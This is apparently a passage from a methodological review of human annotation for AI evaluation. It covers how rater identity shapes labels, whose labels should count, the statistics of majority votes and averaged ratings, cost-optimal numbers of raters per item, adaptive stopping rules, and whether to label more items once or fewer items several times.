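Researchers can also use the model to test the questions themselves. The corpus's creators found that raters did not use the five answers to the genocide question in a sensible order, and cut the answers to two. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer the same questions and found the same fault in three of the questions. The language models agreed well on the violence question (an alpha of 0.758) even though a more extreme answer did not consistently require a more violent comment, so an agreement coefficient alone would not have revealed the fault.

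### Are raters harsher on items about their own group?

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used Kennedy and colleagues' data to test whether raters react more strongly to comments about their own group. Comparing average labels could mislead, since Black raters might be stricter about all comments. The researchers therefore estimated each rater's threshold twice, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting White people, and subtracted one from the other to remove the rater's general strictness.

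They could do this for 4,276 raters. The median Black rater's odds of giving a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high for a comment targeting Black people as for an equally hateful one targeting White people. For the median White rater, the ratio was 0.97. Both groups varied widely, and many raters in each leaned in the opposite direction from their group's median. Liberals leaned more than conservatives towards flagging comments about Black people, and the statistical evidence for this difference was stronger than for the one between Black and White raters.

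A second test added a separate adjustment to the model for each rater and target group. Most raters showed no significant lean, but this is weak evidence that they had none, because they had each judged, on average, at most about six of these comments.

For the third test, the researchers pooled the raters by race and compared eight groups at once, using 55,603 ratings. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more likely to see hatefulness in comments about their own group. Latinx raters were not, despite plenty of data on them. ModelCitizens showed the opposite pattern for posts about Black people, but its raters from outside the group were guessing how members would react. The pooled test is the most useful of the three for a typical dataset, where each person labels too few items to reveal individual leanings.

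The tests cannot show which raters were right. Black raters may notice an insult that White raters miss, or they may see one where none was meant, and the labels would look the same either way. For this reason, Sachdeva and colleagues use the word "sensitivity" instead of "bias".

### Comparing agreement within and between groups

In a third approach, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, test whether members of a group agree more with each other than with everyone else, without estimating true labels or thresholds. They divide Krippendorff's alpha within the group by cross-kappa between members and outsiders. A ratio of 1 means membership makes no difference, while a ratio above 1 means the members share something that outsiders do not.

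To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters without changing the labels, then recalculate the ratio. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a ratio as extreme as the real one. Each rater's labels stay together, so one harsh rater isn't counted as many.

They applied the method to the 104 careful raters in DICES. These combinations of race and gender had ratios that differed significantly from 1:

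| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

With this many groups to test, some ratios will look significant by chance. When Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for that, only the ratio for White men remained significant. Age and gender had no effect on their own.

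Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the White men's cohesion to their preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". This explanation is doubtful, because alpha already corrects for agreement that comes from favouring one label. The men must also have agreed about which conversations were unsafe. Nine men are too few, though, to expect the same of White men in general.

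The low ratios are harder to interpret. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a group such as Asian women contains subgroups whose members agree more with outsiders than with each other, but carelessness could have the same effect. Suppose a third of a group clicks at random and nobody outside it does. Both people are attentive in only 44% of the pairs within the group, compared with 67% of the pairs made up of one member and one outsider. The ratio falls to 0.67 without any difference of opinion. The DICES team had already removed the raters it judged careless, but Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that such raters are easy to miss.

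The method requires knowing each rater's group and works best when many raters from each group label the same items. It can work with fewer labels per item if there are thousands of items. In the 21-country data on offensive comments, which had about 24 labels per comment, the ratios for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22) remained significant after correction.

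Even a solid ratio does not show whether a group's members share a moral outlook or, for example, the same poor training on one labelling platform. Prabhakaran and colleagues raise the possibility of poor training and say that separating good disagreement from bad needs further work.

### Whose labels should count?

Once a team knows how its raters differ, it still has to choose a standard, which is usually the majority view. A company that moderates a public site must apply one rule to everyone, and following the majority of users gives each of them an equal say. Majority voting also removes most careless errors. But the same people may be outvoted every time. If nurses are a small minority of the population, their judgment of dosing advice will never become the gold label, even though they know the subject best.

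Perspectivists want to keep the whole spread of labels. Xu and Jurgens credit Federico Cabitza and colleagues (2023) with setting out this position formally. Valerio Basile, one of those colleagues, had already argued in 2021 that evaluation needs to take disagreement into account, and Barbara Plank's 2022 paper on "human label variation" puts "problem" in quotation marks in its title. The best argument for keeping the spread is that a single label misdescribes an item on which people are divided. If 60% of people take offence at a reply, a model that rates it as 60% likely to offend is more accurate than one that is certain either way.

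Critics can argue that the spread of labels contains mistakes as well as opinions. If one rater in ten picks "safe" or "unsafe" at random, a response that no attentive person objects to will still get about 5% "unsafe" labels. Majority vote would hide this error, but someone who reads the full spread might mistake the 5% for a small group with a real concern. Differences between groups don't always reflect different perspectives either, as POPQUORN's reading questions showed.

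This is a good argument against treating every label as valid, but a weaker argument against storing every label, because a team needs the individual labels to look for careless raters later.

Suvarna and colleagues take a different view, arguing that the gold standard for toxicity should be the labels of the people an item targets, since they know from experience which remarks do harm. Outsiders may also misread reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly way. If outsiders only lack context, supplying it should reduce their disagreement with members. When Suvarna and colleagues added a surrounding conversation to the posts, members and outsiders disagreed less about posts targeting Asian and Black people but more about posts targeting the other six groups. This is only a rough test because the conversations were machine-written, but it suggests that missing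 context does not fully explain the disagreement.

The main objection is that members of a targeted group disagree with one another. Sachdeva and colleagues found a wide range of leanings among Black raters, so three members cannot represent the whole group. Some comments also target several groups at once. A rule that only members may label attacks on their group would also leave them to read most of the abuse. Sachdeva and colleagues want to avoid this by training raters from the majority group to be as sensitive as the minority's raters. That would spread the burden, but it assumes that the minority's labels are right, which is the point in dispute.

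Gordon and colleagues (2022) make the choice explicit in *Jury Learning*. As Zhang and Çöltekin describe the method, a model learns to predict each rater's label from the text, the rater's identity and their demographic traits. The user chooses how many jurors come from each group, and the system draws a matching jury and combines its predicted votes. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would call a reply unsafe, a jury with nine members from A and three from B would, on average, give 55% of its votes to "unsafe". With three from A and nine from B, the average would be 45%, and the verdict would usually change.

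Every dataset already has a jury, usually made up of whoever accepted the task, and it is better to choose it openly. But the jurors' votes are only a model's predictions. Demographic traits are weak predictors of how an individual will label an item, so the model must rely on each person's earlier labels, which are often few. Someone also has to decide how many seats each group should have, and there is no statistical answer to that. Xu and Jurgens observe that most work on fairness in this area describes differences between groups without defining a fair result.

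### Removing errors without removing dissent

Some recent methods try to filter out mistakes while keeping real differences of opinion. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by allowing each group of raters its own true label for every item. In this model, a rater who tries gives their own group's answer. In the nurse example, a team that entered "nurse" and "layperson" as groups would get one answer per group for each reply about doses, and the nurses would no longer look careless.

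Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data because the right answers are known only there. They simulated 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the two groups disagreed on more items, MACE, Dawid–Skene and majority vote got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's trust scores also tracked the raters' true reliability better than MACE's did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.58. However, the simulated raters followed the rules that NUTMEG assumes, so real raters are likely to be harder to classify.

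Recovering a small group's answers takes many more labels per item. When 30% of the simulated raters were in the minority, five labels per item recovered 92% of the minority's answers. When only 10% were, even 15 labels per item recovered less than that. With random assignment, an item with five labels has a 59% chance of having no rater from a group that makes up 10% of the pool. Recruiting more people from the group would solve this more cheaply than buying extra labels from everyone.

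On real data the results were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models on POPQUORN and tested how well they predicted the spread of labels from new raters. For politeness, NUTMEG's cleaned labels produced better predictions than majority labels, MACE labels or the full set of individual labels, but for offensiveness the differences were not significant. The model trained on individual labels was also a fairly weak baseline, because it had only a few labels per rater to learn from.

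NUTMEG can protect a group's views only if the team records who belongs to that group. If the dataset lists age and race but not occupation, the method will treat the nurses as a few unreliable members of a larger group. It also assumes that each group, rather than the whole pool, has one true answer, on which all members who try will agree. Ivey and colleagues mention that researchers could group raters by their labelling behaviour instead, but they did not test this. Researchers might then mistake careless raters who all click "safe" for a group that shares an opinion.

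A more direct approach is to ask raters for their reasons. According to Ivey and colleagues, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) collected raters' explanations of their labels for whether one sentence follows from another, and used them to separate errors from valid disagreement. This takes more work than a statistical filter and can't be done for an old dataset whose raters are no longer available. For a new dataset, a team could reduce the work by asking only about items on which a rater disagrees with the others. For example, Nurse D could explain in a sentence why a second sleeping tablet is dangerous, while rater F probably couldn't give a reason for marking the threat as safe.

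## How much noise does each extra rater remove, and at what cost?

The second label on an item usually adds more information than the tenth, though both cost the same. How fast the benefit shrinks depends on how noisy a single label is, and some errors remain no matter how many people label the item.

### How often is a majority right?

Suppose that each item has one correct label and that every rater picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, calculate how often the majority is right by adding up the outcomes in which correct labels outnumber wrong ones. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation gives:

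| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

When each rater is right 70% of the time, going from one rater to three raises the majority vote's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, going from three to five adds 5.3, and going from five to seven adds 3.7. When raters are usually wrong, as laypeople might be about drug doses, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate.

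A majority can also do worse than its best member. If three independent raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the company would do slightly better with the best rater alone, if it knew who that was.

The formula also assumes that all items are equally hard, which makes extra raters look more useful than they are. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the items and can only guess on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is right 74.6% of the time instead of 83.7%, and adding more raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above 75%.

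### The reliability of an average

Many evaluations use the average of several ratings instead of a majority vote. Suppose that 30% of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between items and the other 70% from the raters and the moment. The reliability of one rating is then 0.3. Averaging K independent ratings leaves the differences between items as they are and divides the rest by K, so the reliability becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/K). For any single-rating reliability r, this is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910:

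reliability of the average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

| Reliability of one rating | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Most papers report only how well single raters agree, even when everyone who uses the dataset works with averaged ratings. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that papers should measure the reliability of the combined ratings in these cases. They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between the combined ratings from two repetitions of the whole labelling, with k ratings per item in each. Any agreement coefficient can be used by applying it to the combined ratings instead of single ones.

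Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity. They repeated the labelling twice on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 13 new ratings per pair each time. Single ratings from the two repetitions had an alpha of 0.574, which many researchers would consider too low, while averages of 13 ratings had an alpha of 0.940. With only two ratings per pair, the Spearman–Brown formula predicted well how alpha would rise as more ratings were averaged, so a small pilot can show roughly how many raters a project needs.

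The formula works for averages of numerical ratings. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, so a team has to repeat the labelling or simulate repetitions by drawing at random from its existing labels. They recommend reporting the single-rater reliability as well. This is useful because a high k-rater reliability means that a new panel would produce nearly the same averages, which can happen even if the people on each panel disagree strongly.

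Emotion labels show the same diminishing returns. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each revealed label improves a forecast of a panel's labels. In three collections of dialogues, the second extra label improved the forecast only 32 to 38% as much as the first.

Some uses need about 20 or more raters per item. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on different numbers of labels per item from a dataset with 100 per item. About ten labels gave most of the improvement in matching the spread of human answers, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that adding raters beyond about 20 brings only marginal gains in measuring how polarized they are. These thresholds depend on the datasets, but halving the random error in an item's average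 rating always takes four times as many independent raters.

### Labels and distinct raters

So far we have treated each label as an independent draw, but in practice one person labels many items. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, accounts for this by assigning a separate variance to each source of variation.

Take the average score of one chatbot over N replies, with K ratings per reply. Each rating is again the sum of the item's level, the rater's severity and a remainder, which here covers both the rater's reaction to the item and momentary error. R different people share the work equally. Averaging divides the variance V of each part by its number of independent draws, which are N items, R raters and N × K remainders:

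variance of the average = V(item)/N + V(rater)/R + V(remainder)/(N × K)

Only the last term contains K. Here is the typical error on a five-point scale if the variances are 0.4 for items, 0.3 for raters and 0.8 for the remainder:

| Items | Labels per item | Total labels | Distinct raters | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.08 |
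| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.03 |

Doubling the number of labels from the same five people barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 5,000 labels over 50 people cuts it by two thirds.

When the same raters score every model, as in the emoji benchmark, their severity cancels out but their leanings towards particular models do not. The textbook chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab gives the error for comparisons in which all R raters score every model on all N items:

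error variance = V(model × item)/N + V(model × rater)/R + V(remainder)/(N × R)

The chapter calculates the generalizability coefficient, a form of reliability, by dividing the variance between models by the sum of that variance and this error. With invented but plausible values (0.05 between models, and 0.5, 0.03 and 0.8 for the three parts of the error), three raters and 290 items give a coefficient of 0.80. Using ten times as many items raises it to 0.83. Using ten raters on the original 290 items raises it to 0.91, with a third as many labels as the larger item set requires. A team can estimate the variances in a pilot, then calculate the coefficient for different values of N and R.

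Ignoring shared raters makes results look too certain, as in the POPQUORN analysis. In the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, the same people rated a whole batch of 20 comments. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used these ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* to simulate comparisons between a model that matched the human labels and one with 30% of its answers scrambled. When the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, 500 labels were enough to tell the models apart on most measures, but the same measures took 1,000 to 2,500 labels when it kept the batches together. The simulation tried only a few budget sizes, so the two- to fivefold increase is approximate. Correcting for shared raters requires a dataset with an anonymous identifier for each rater.

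### What extra raters cannot fix

The error shrinks towards zero only if the pool represents the right people. Suppose 80% of raters each flag 20% of items as unsafe and the other 20% each flag 50%. The expected share of "unsafe" labels is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. If users are evenly divided between the two types, the share should be 35%. Collecting five independent labels for each of a thousand items would reduce the random error to about 0.6 points, but the estimate would stay 9 points too low however many labels the company added.

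*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulates this problem with 3,000 real tweets. Half of the simulated population is less likely than average to call a tweet offensive (type A), and half is more likely to (type B). One dataset has six labels per tweet from type A and three from type B. Another adds three more type A labels per tweet, giving it as many labels (12) as a representative dataset but moving it further from the population. If each type differs from the average by 30 percentage points, the share of "offensive" labels is about 10 points too low with nine labels and 15 points too low with 12, except on tweets where a 30-point shift would take a type's rate below 0% or above 100%.

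Their remedy, which comes from opinion polling, is to weight each rater's label by the rater's group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the example with the 26%, the majority type gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the minority type 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which restores the 35%. Eckman and colleagues achieved the same effect by duplicating type B's labels. Models trained on the adjusted data were then about as good at estimating the share of people who would be offended as models trained on representative data. The adjustment did not help with hate speech overall, which was much rarer in the tweets. The models' F1 scores hardly differed in any of these cases, so a team that checked only F1 would have missed the bias.

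Weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few people now count for many. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces a standard formula for this size to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Under that formula, 100 labels with weights of 0.625 and 2.5 are only as informative as 64 from a balanced pool. Weighting also requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and it can't help a group with no raters.

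A smaller shared error also limits the benefit of adding raters. In a paper on clinical trials, *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, A'Hern (2021) gives the variance of an average of m correlated measurements as (s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where s² is the variance of one measurement and ρ is the correlation. If raters' errors on the same item correlate at 0.1, perhaps because some of them misread the same ambiguous instruction, averaging ten raters reduces the variance about as much as averaging five independent ones. A hundred raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than ten.

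### The best number of labels for a given price

Suppose a company wants to estimate how unsafe a chatbot's replies are on average. For each item, it pays an item cost to have someone write the prompt or obtain a real conversation, plus a label cost for each label. With K raters per item, a budget B buys B / (item cost + K × label cost) items.

Let V(between) be the variance between items and V(within) the variance among ratings of the same item. Assume that the company uses enough different raters for the labels to count as independent. The variance of the average is (V(between) + V(within)/K) / N. Substituting the number of items that the budget buys gives:

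variance = (V(between) + V(within)/K) × (item cost + K × label cost) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, two of which do not depend on K. Of the others, K × V(between) × label cost grows with K, and V(within) × item cost / K shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

best K = √( (item cost / label cost) × (V(within) / V(between)) )

If an item costs $2, a label costs $0.50 and ratings vary four times as much within items as between them, the best K is √(4 × 4) = 4. With a budget of $4,000 and V(between) set to 1, the choices compare as follows:

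| Labels per item | Items | Variance of the average | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.00313 | +56% |
| 2 | 1,333 | 0.00225 | +13% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.00200 | best |
| 8 | 667 | 0.00225 | +13% |

A single label per item is a poor choice here. A second label raises the price of each item by 20%, from $2.50 to $3, but improves precision as much as collecting 67% more items would. Beyond that, the exact number matters little, since anything from two to eight labels is within 13% of the best. This helps because the company can only guess the variances before a pilot.

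If items are free, the formula gives zero, so the company should buy one label per item and label as many items as it can afford. Items are nearly free when the company has millions of stored chatbot conversations and permission to use them. Reading time counts toward the cost of each label rather than the item, because every rater has to read the conversation.

All of this applies to estimating an average. Comparing two models or describing the spread of opinion on each item can require a different K. A company that needs the right label for every item has to pay for enough raters to get the hard items right.

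### What labels cost

Simple crowd labels remain very cheap. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk checked explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to. They were paid $0.06 for a task with 15 images, or $0.004 per label. In the study's simulations, one or two raters per image worked best for most budgets, as expected when images cost almost nothing. Wong and Paritosh paid their Mechanical Turk workers about $9.50 an hour.

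Expert judgement costs far more. A job board's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms, with typical rates between $35 and $150. Offers for similar expertise vary widely. The same board's *The AI Training Rate Card* showed one platform advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December, while another advertised $24. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys that rate in October to teach and grade models.

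These are advertised rates, and many of the jobs involve other work than labelling. They still allow a rough comparison once we assume how long a label takes:

| Work | Pay | Assumed time per label | Cost per label | 1,000 items with 5 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd ratings of images | $0.06 per 15 labels | – | $0.004 | $20 |
| Crowd ratings of word pairs | $9.50 an hour | 20 seconds | $0.05 | $260 |
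| Median advertised AI training job | $50 an hour | 2 minutes | $1.67 | $8,300 |
| Attorney grading a legal answer | $400 an hour | 10 minutes | $67 | $333,000 |

Platform fees would be extra. Going from three raters to ten raises the reliability of an average from 0.56 to 0.81, but at the attorneys' price it adds nearly $47,000 for every hundred items. Even when labels are expensive, the best K can be more than 1. If a realistic legal question costs $200 to write and the variance ratio is again 4, the formula gives three or four attorneys per answer.

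### Buying extra labels only where raters conflict

Paying for the same number of raters on every item wastes money on the easy ones. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) measured how widely questions vary in difficulty, using 250,000 answers to 2,700 questions from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. Each question had at least 50 answers, and they judged how easy it was by the gap between the two most popular answers. The gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range. If 95% of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, one rater matches the majority of the pool 95% of the time. A majority vote needs nine raters to match it as often when opinion is split 75 to 25, and about 65 when it is split 60 to 40.

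The simplest adaptive rule is to ask two raters and bring in a third only if they disagree. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) describes a general version that stops once the remaining raters can't change the majority, so it always produces the same gold label as asking everyone. If raters are right 70% of the time, the first two agree on 58% of items, so the average is 2.42 labels per item instead of three, a saving of 19%. With up to five raters, the average is 3.9 labels instead of five, a saving of 22%.

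More elaborate rules estimate how confident the team can be after each label. The method in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) starts with two experts and uses each expert's estimated accuracy to calculate the probability that the leading answer is correct. Suppose both experts are right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question. The probability that their answer is correct is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If the team requires 95%, it asks a third expert, and a third matching answer raises the probability to 98%. On three datasets, one of them artificial, the method used up to 50% fewer expert answers than a fixed panel with similar accuracy.

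Other teams have tried to improve label quality rather than collect fewer labels. *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution* (Sun, Kotek and colleagues, 2020) reports that a method developed at Apple reduced labelling error by as much as 20 to 30% compared with common strategies. Adaptive labelling is also available commercially through Rapidata's *Early Stopping* feature, which lets customers stop collecting labels once a set number of raters agree, or once a confidence score based on raters' past reliability is high enough.

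A stopping rule needs an upper limit on labels per item, such as the ten that *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) uses as an example. Without one, an item on which people are evenly divided could keep receiving labels for a very long time, even though it may have no correct answer.

Adaptive rules also hide some of the disagreement among raters. If 80% of the pool would call a reply unsafe, three raters are unanimous 52% of the time. Under the rule that stops when the first two labels match, the reply looks unanimous 68% of the time. Anyone who later uses these labels to study how much raters disagree will overestimate their agreement.

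These rules' most serious weakness is that they stop earliest when raters share a mistake. If nurses make up 10% of the pool, the first two raters to see the polite advice about a second sleeping tablet are both laypeople 81% of the time. If both mark it safe, no nurse sees it. A method that ranks experts by their agreement with past answers can make this worse by moving a dissenting nurse to the back of the queue. A second pool that relabels a random sample of items, as Wong and colleagues propose, can expose some of these errors.

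## Is it better to label more items once or fewer items many times?

A company that can pay for 1,000 labels could have 1,000 replies labelled once each or 50 replies labelled by 20 people each. Korn and Welty compare this to judging a restaurant by having 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people all try the same 50 meals. Researchers have given opposite advice. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, prove that one label per item is best for finding the better of two classifiers, while Pandita and colleagues conclude in *Forest vs Tree* that reliable comparisons usually take more than ten labels per item. The two teams disagree largely because they score the models differently.

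### Why one label can be enough

Suppose the company is comparing two filters that mark replies as safe or unsafe. Filter A is correct on 85% of replies and filter B on 80%. When the filters agree, the label affects both scores equally, so the comparison depends only on the replies where they disagree. Exactly one filter is correct on each of these, because there are only two possible answers. Suppose A alone is correct on 10% of all replies and B alone on 5%.

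Dorner and Hardt score each reply +1 if the label matches only A, −1 if it matches only B, and 0 if the filters agree. The average score is A's lead in measured accuracy. Suppose only A is correct on 10% of replies and only B is correct on 5%, so that A would lead by 5 points with perfect labels. If raters are right 70% of the time, a single label is expected to match only A on 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5% of replies and only B on 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.5%. A's expected lead is then 2 points. In general, if labels have accuracy q, the expected lead is the true lead multiplied by 2q − 1.

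A majority of three such raters is right 78.4% of the time, which raises the expected lead to 2.8 points, 1.42 times its previous size. But the same budget covers only a third as many replies, so the random error in the lead grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The company is worse off because the error grows more than the lead does.

This is true for raters of any accuracy above chance. A majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Using this in place of q and dividing the new lead by the old one gives:

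(2 × (3q² − 2q³) − 1) / (2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q)

The right-hand side is largest when raters are barely better than a coin toss, and even then it only approaches 1.5, which is less than 1.73. Dorner and Hardt extend the calculation to larger panels with an odd number of raters. For the two filters and a budget of 900 labels, the results are approximately:

| Labels per reply | Replies | Expected lead of filter A | Chance that A comes out ahead |
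|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 2.0 points | 94% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.8 points | 90% |
| 5 | 180 | 3.4 points | 88% |
| 9 | 100 | 4.0 points | 85% |

Comparing the lead with its random error is only a rough guide to how often the worse filter wins. Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the chance of a rare outcome shrinks as a sample grows. If a label matches only A's decision with probability x and only B's with probability y, and the filters agree with probability z, the chance of picking the wrong filter from n replies shrinks roughly like (2√(xy) + z)ⁿ. In the example, three more labels reduce this chance by about 0.40% if they go to three new replies and by about 0.27% if they all go to one. A company that used three raters per reply would therefore need nearly 50% more labels than one that used a single rater to be equally sure of its choice.

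The proof only covers budgets above some unspecified size. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for every budget, and they found no exception in a search of more than four billion combinations of settings. Their method also requires far fewer labels for leaderboards than the usual formula, Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,500 items labeled once each and labels that are right 75% of the time, their method guarantees with 95% confidence that a model with 85% accuracy will score higher than about 17 rivals with 75% accuracy. At that budget, Hoeffding's inequality cannot guarantee a correct comparison of even two models.

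You can label more items and still test every model on the same ones. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) recommends using the same items because otherwise one model may get easier ones. In the example, if the company tested each filter on separate replies, it would need about three times as many replies per filter to be equally sure of the ranking.

### Where the theorem stops applying

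The theorem applies only if raters are right more often than not on every item. "Right" here means the answer that most of the rater pool would give, so the theorem doesn't help when most of the pool is mistaken. If the advice about a second sleeping tablet is unsafe but most of the pool considers it safe, more single labels will only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

The theorem also requires labels to be at least as accurate on the items where only the better model is right as on those where only the worse one is. Suppose filter A is good at spotting subtle dangers and filter B at spotting crude insults. Only A is right on 10% of replies, and raters label those correctly 60% of the time. Only B is right on 5%, and raters label those correctly 90% of the time. With single labels, A's expected lead is (0.6 − 0.4) × 10 − (0.9 − 0.1) × 5 = −2 points, so labelling more replies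 makes the worse filter more likely to win. Taking a majority vote among more raters shrinks B's lead, but A moves ahead only with 11 raters per reply.

Dorner and Hardt consider such cases unusual. They argue that a good classifier mostly fails on the hardest items, where raters also make more mistakes, and that this pattern favours single labels. The main exception they discuss is a worse classifier that has learned the raters' mistakes, for example because its developers trained it on part of the test set. Their argument is convincing if people and models find the same items hard, but weaker if a filter's main advantage is catching things most people miss.

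The comparison also depends on an assumption about how much replies vary in difficulty. Majority voting improves accuracy less when difficulty varies widely. If difficulty varied much more among the replies that only B gets right than among those that only A gets right, majority voting would strengthen A's support more than B's, and several labels per reply might be better.

Dorner and Hardt's advice also depends on new items costing almost nothing. With raters who are right 70% of the time, three labels per reply increase the lead by a factor of 1.42, which is as useful as having twice as many replies (1.42² = 2.02). If a reply costs as much to obtain as one label, a reply with one label costs two units and a reply with three labels costs four. The same budget then covers twice as many replies with single labels, so the two designs are about equally good. If replies cost more than this,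 three labels are better. With raters who are right 90% of the time, three labels are better only if a reply costs more than about four times as much as a label. A realistic legal question that costs $200 to write and $67 to grade costs about three times as much to write as to grade, so three labels are better with the 70% raters but not quite with the 90% raters.

Single labels also give a poor estimate of a model's accuracy. In the example, filter A would agree with 64% of the labels and filter B with 62%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 80%. If the company knows that raters are right 70% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated to the filters', it can correct A's score: (0.64 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.85. It can estimate the raters' accuracy by collecting a second label on a random subset of replies, since two raters who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of replies.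 This estimate will be too high if some replies are much harder than others.

Dorner and Hardt think that collecting several labels per reply might be competitive in two cases the theorem leaves open: when there are more than two possible answers, and when a third rater is asked only if the first two disagree. For yes-or-no labels, the second case seems unlikely to be competitive, at least by the rough comparison of lead and random error. With 70% accurate raters, the rule uses an average of 2.42 labels per reply to gain what labelling twice as many replies once would provide. It also saves too few labels at every other level of accuracy.

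Despite the paper's title, Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item for a small sample before the main evaluation. Disagreements in this sample can reveal unclear instructions or a need for raters with particular expertise. A team could not discover these problems from single labels.

### Translations rated once or twice

The theorem assumes a simple model of how raters make mistakes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested the same choice on real translation ratings. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation by type and severity, and a formula converted the marks into a score. The data covered 181 documents, with 15 German and 13 Chinese translations of each, mostly by machines. Three translators rated every version of a document.

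Riley and colleagues drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies, then checked how often two studies with the same design agreed. They counted two studies as agreeing only if every statistically significant difference in one pointed in the same direction in the other. Pairs of studies with one rating per translation consistently agreed more often than pairs with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

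This is partly because much of the disagreement between translators about single documents averages out over many documents, even when only one translator rates each document. Riley and colleagues measured how similarly two translators ranked the systems, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Chinese, the average was 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 across all the documents that both had rated. For German, it rose from 0.40 to 0.69.

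It also mattered which translator rated what. The German studies were about twice as stable when the same person rated every system's version of a document as when the researchers assigned versions without this rule. With one rating per translation, a strict rater who sees more of one system's work can easily skew the comparison against that system. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread helped too, especially in studies that did not give every version of a document to the same rater.

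These raters were trained professionals who knew the task well, and the study did not compare more than two ratings per translation. The best choice depends on whether scores vary more between items or between raters. In the emoji benchmark, differences between raters accounted for four times as much of the variation as differences between sentences, so adding sentences while keeping the same three raters would have achieved little. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking can also be wrong if all the raters share a preference.

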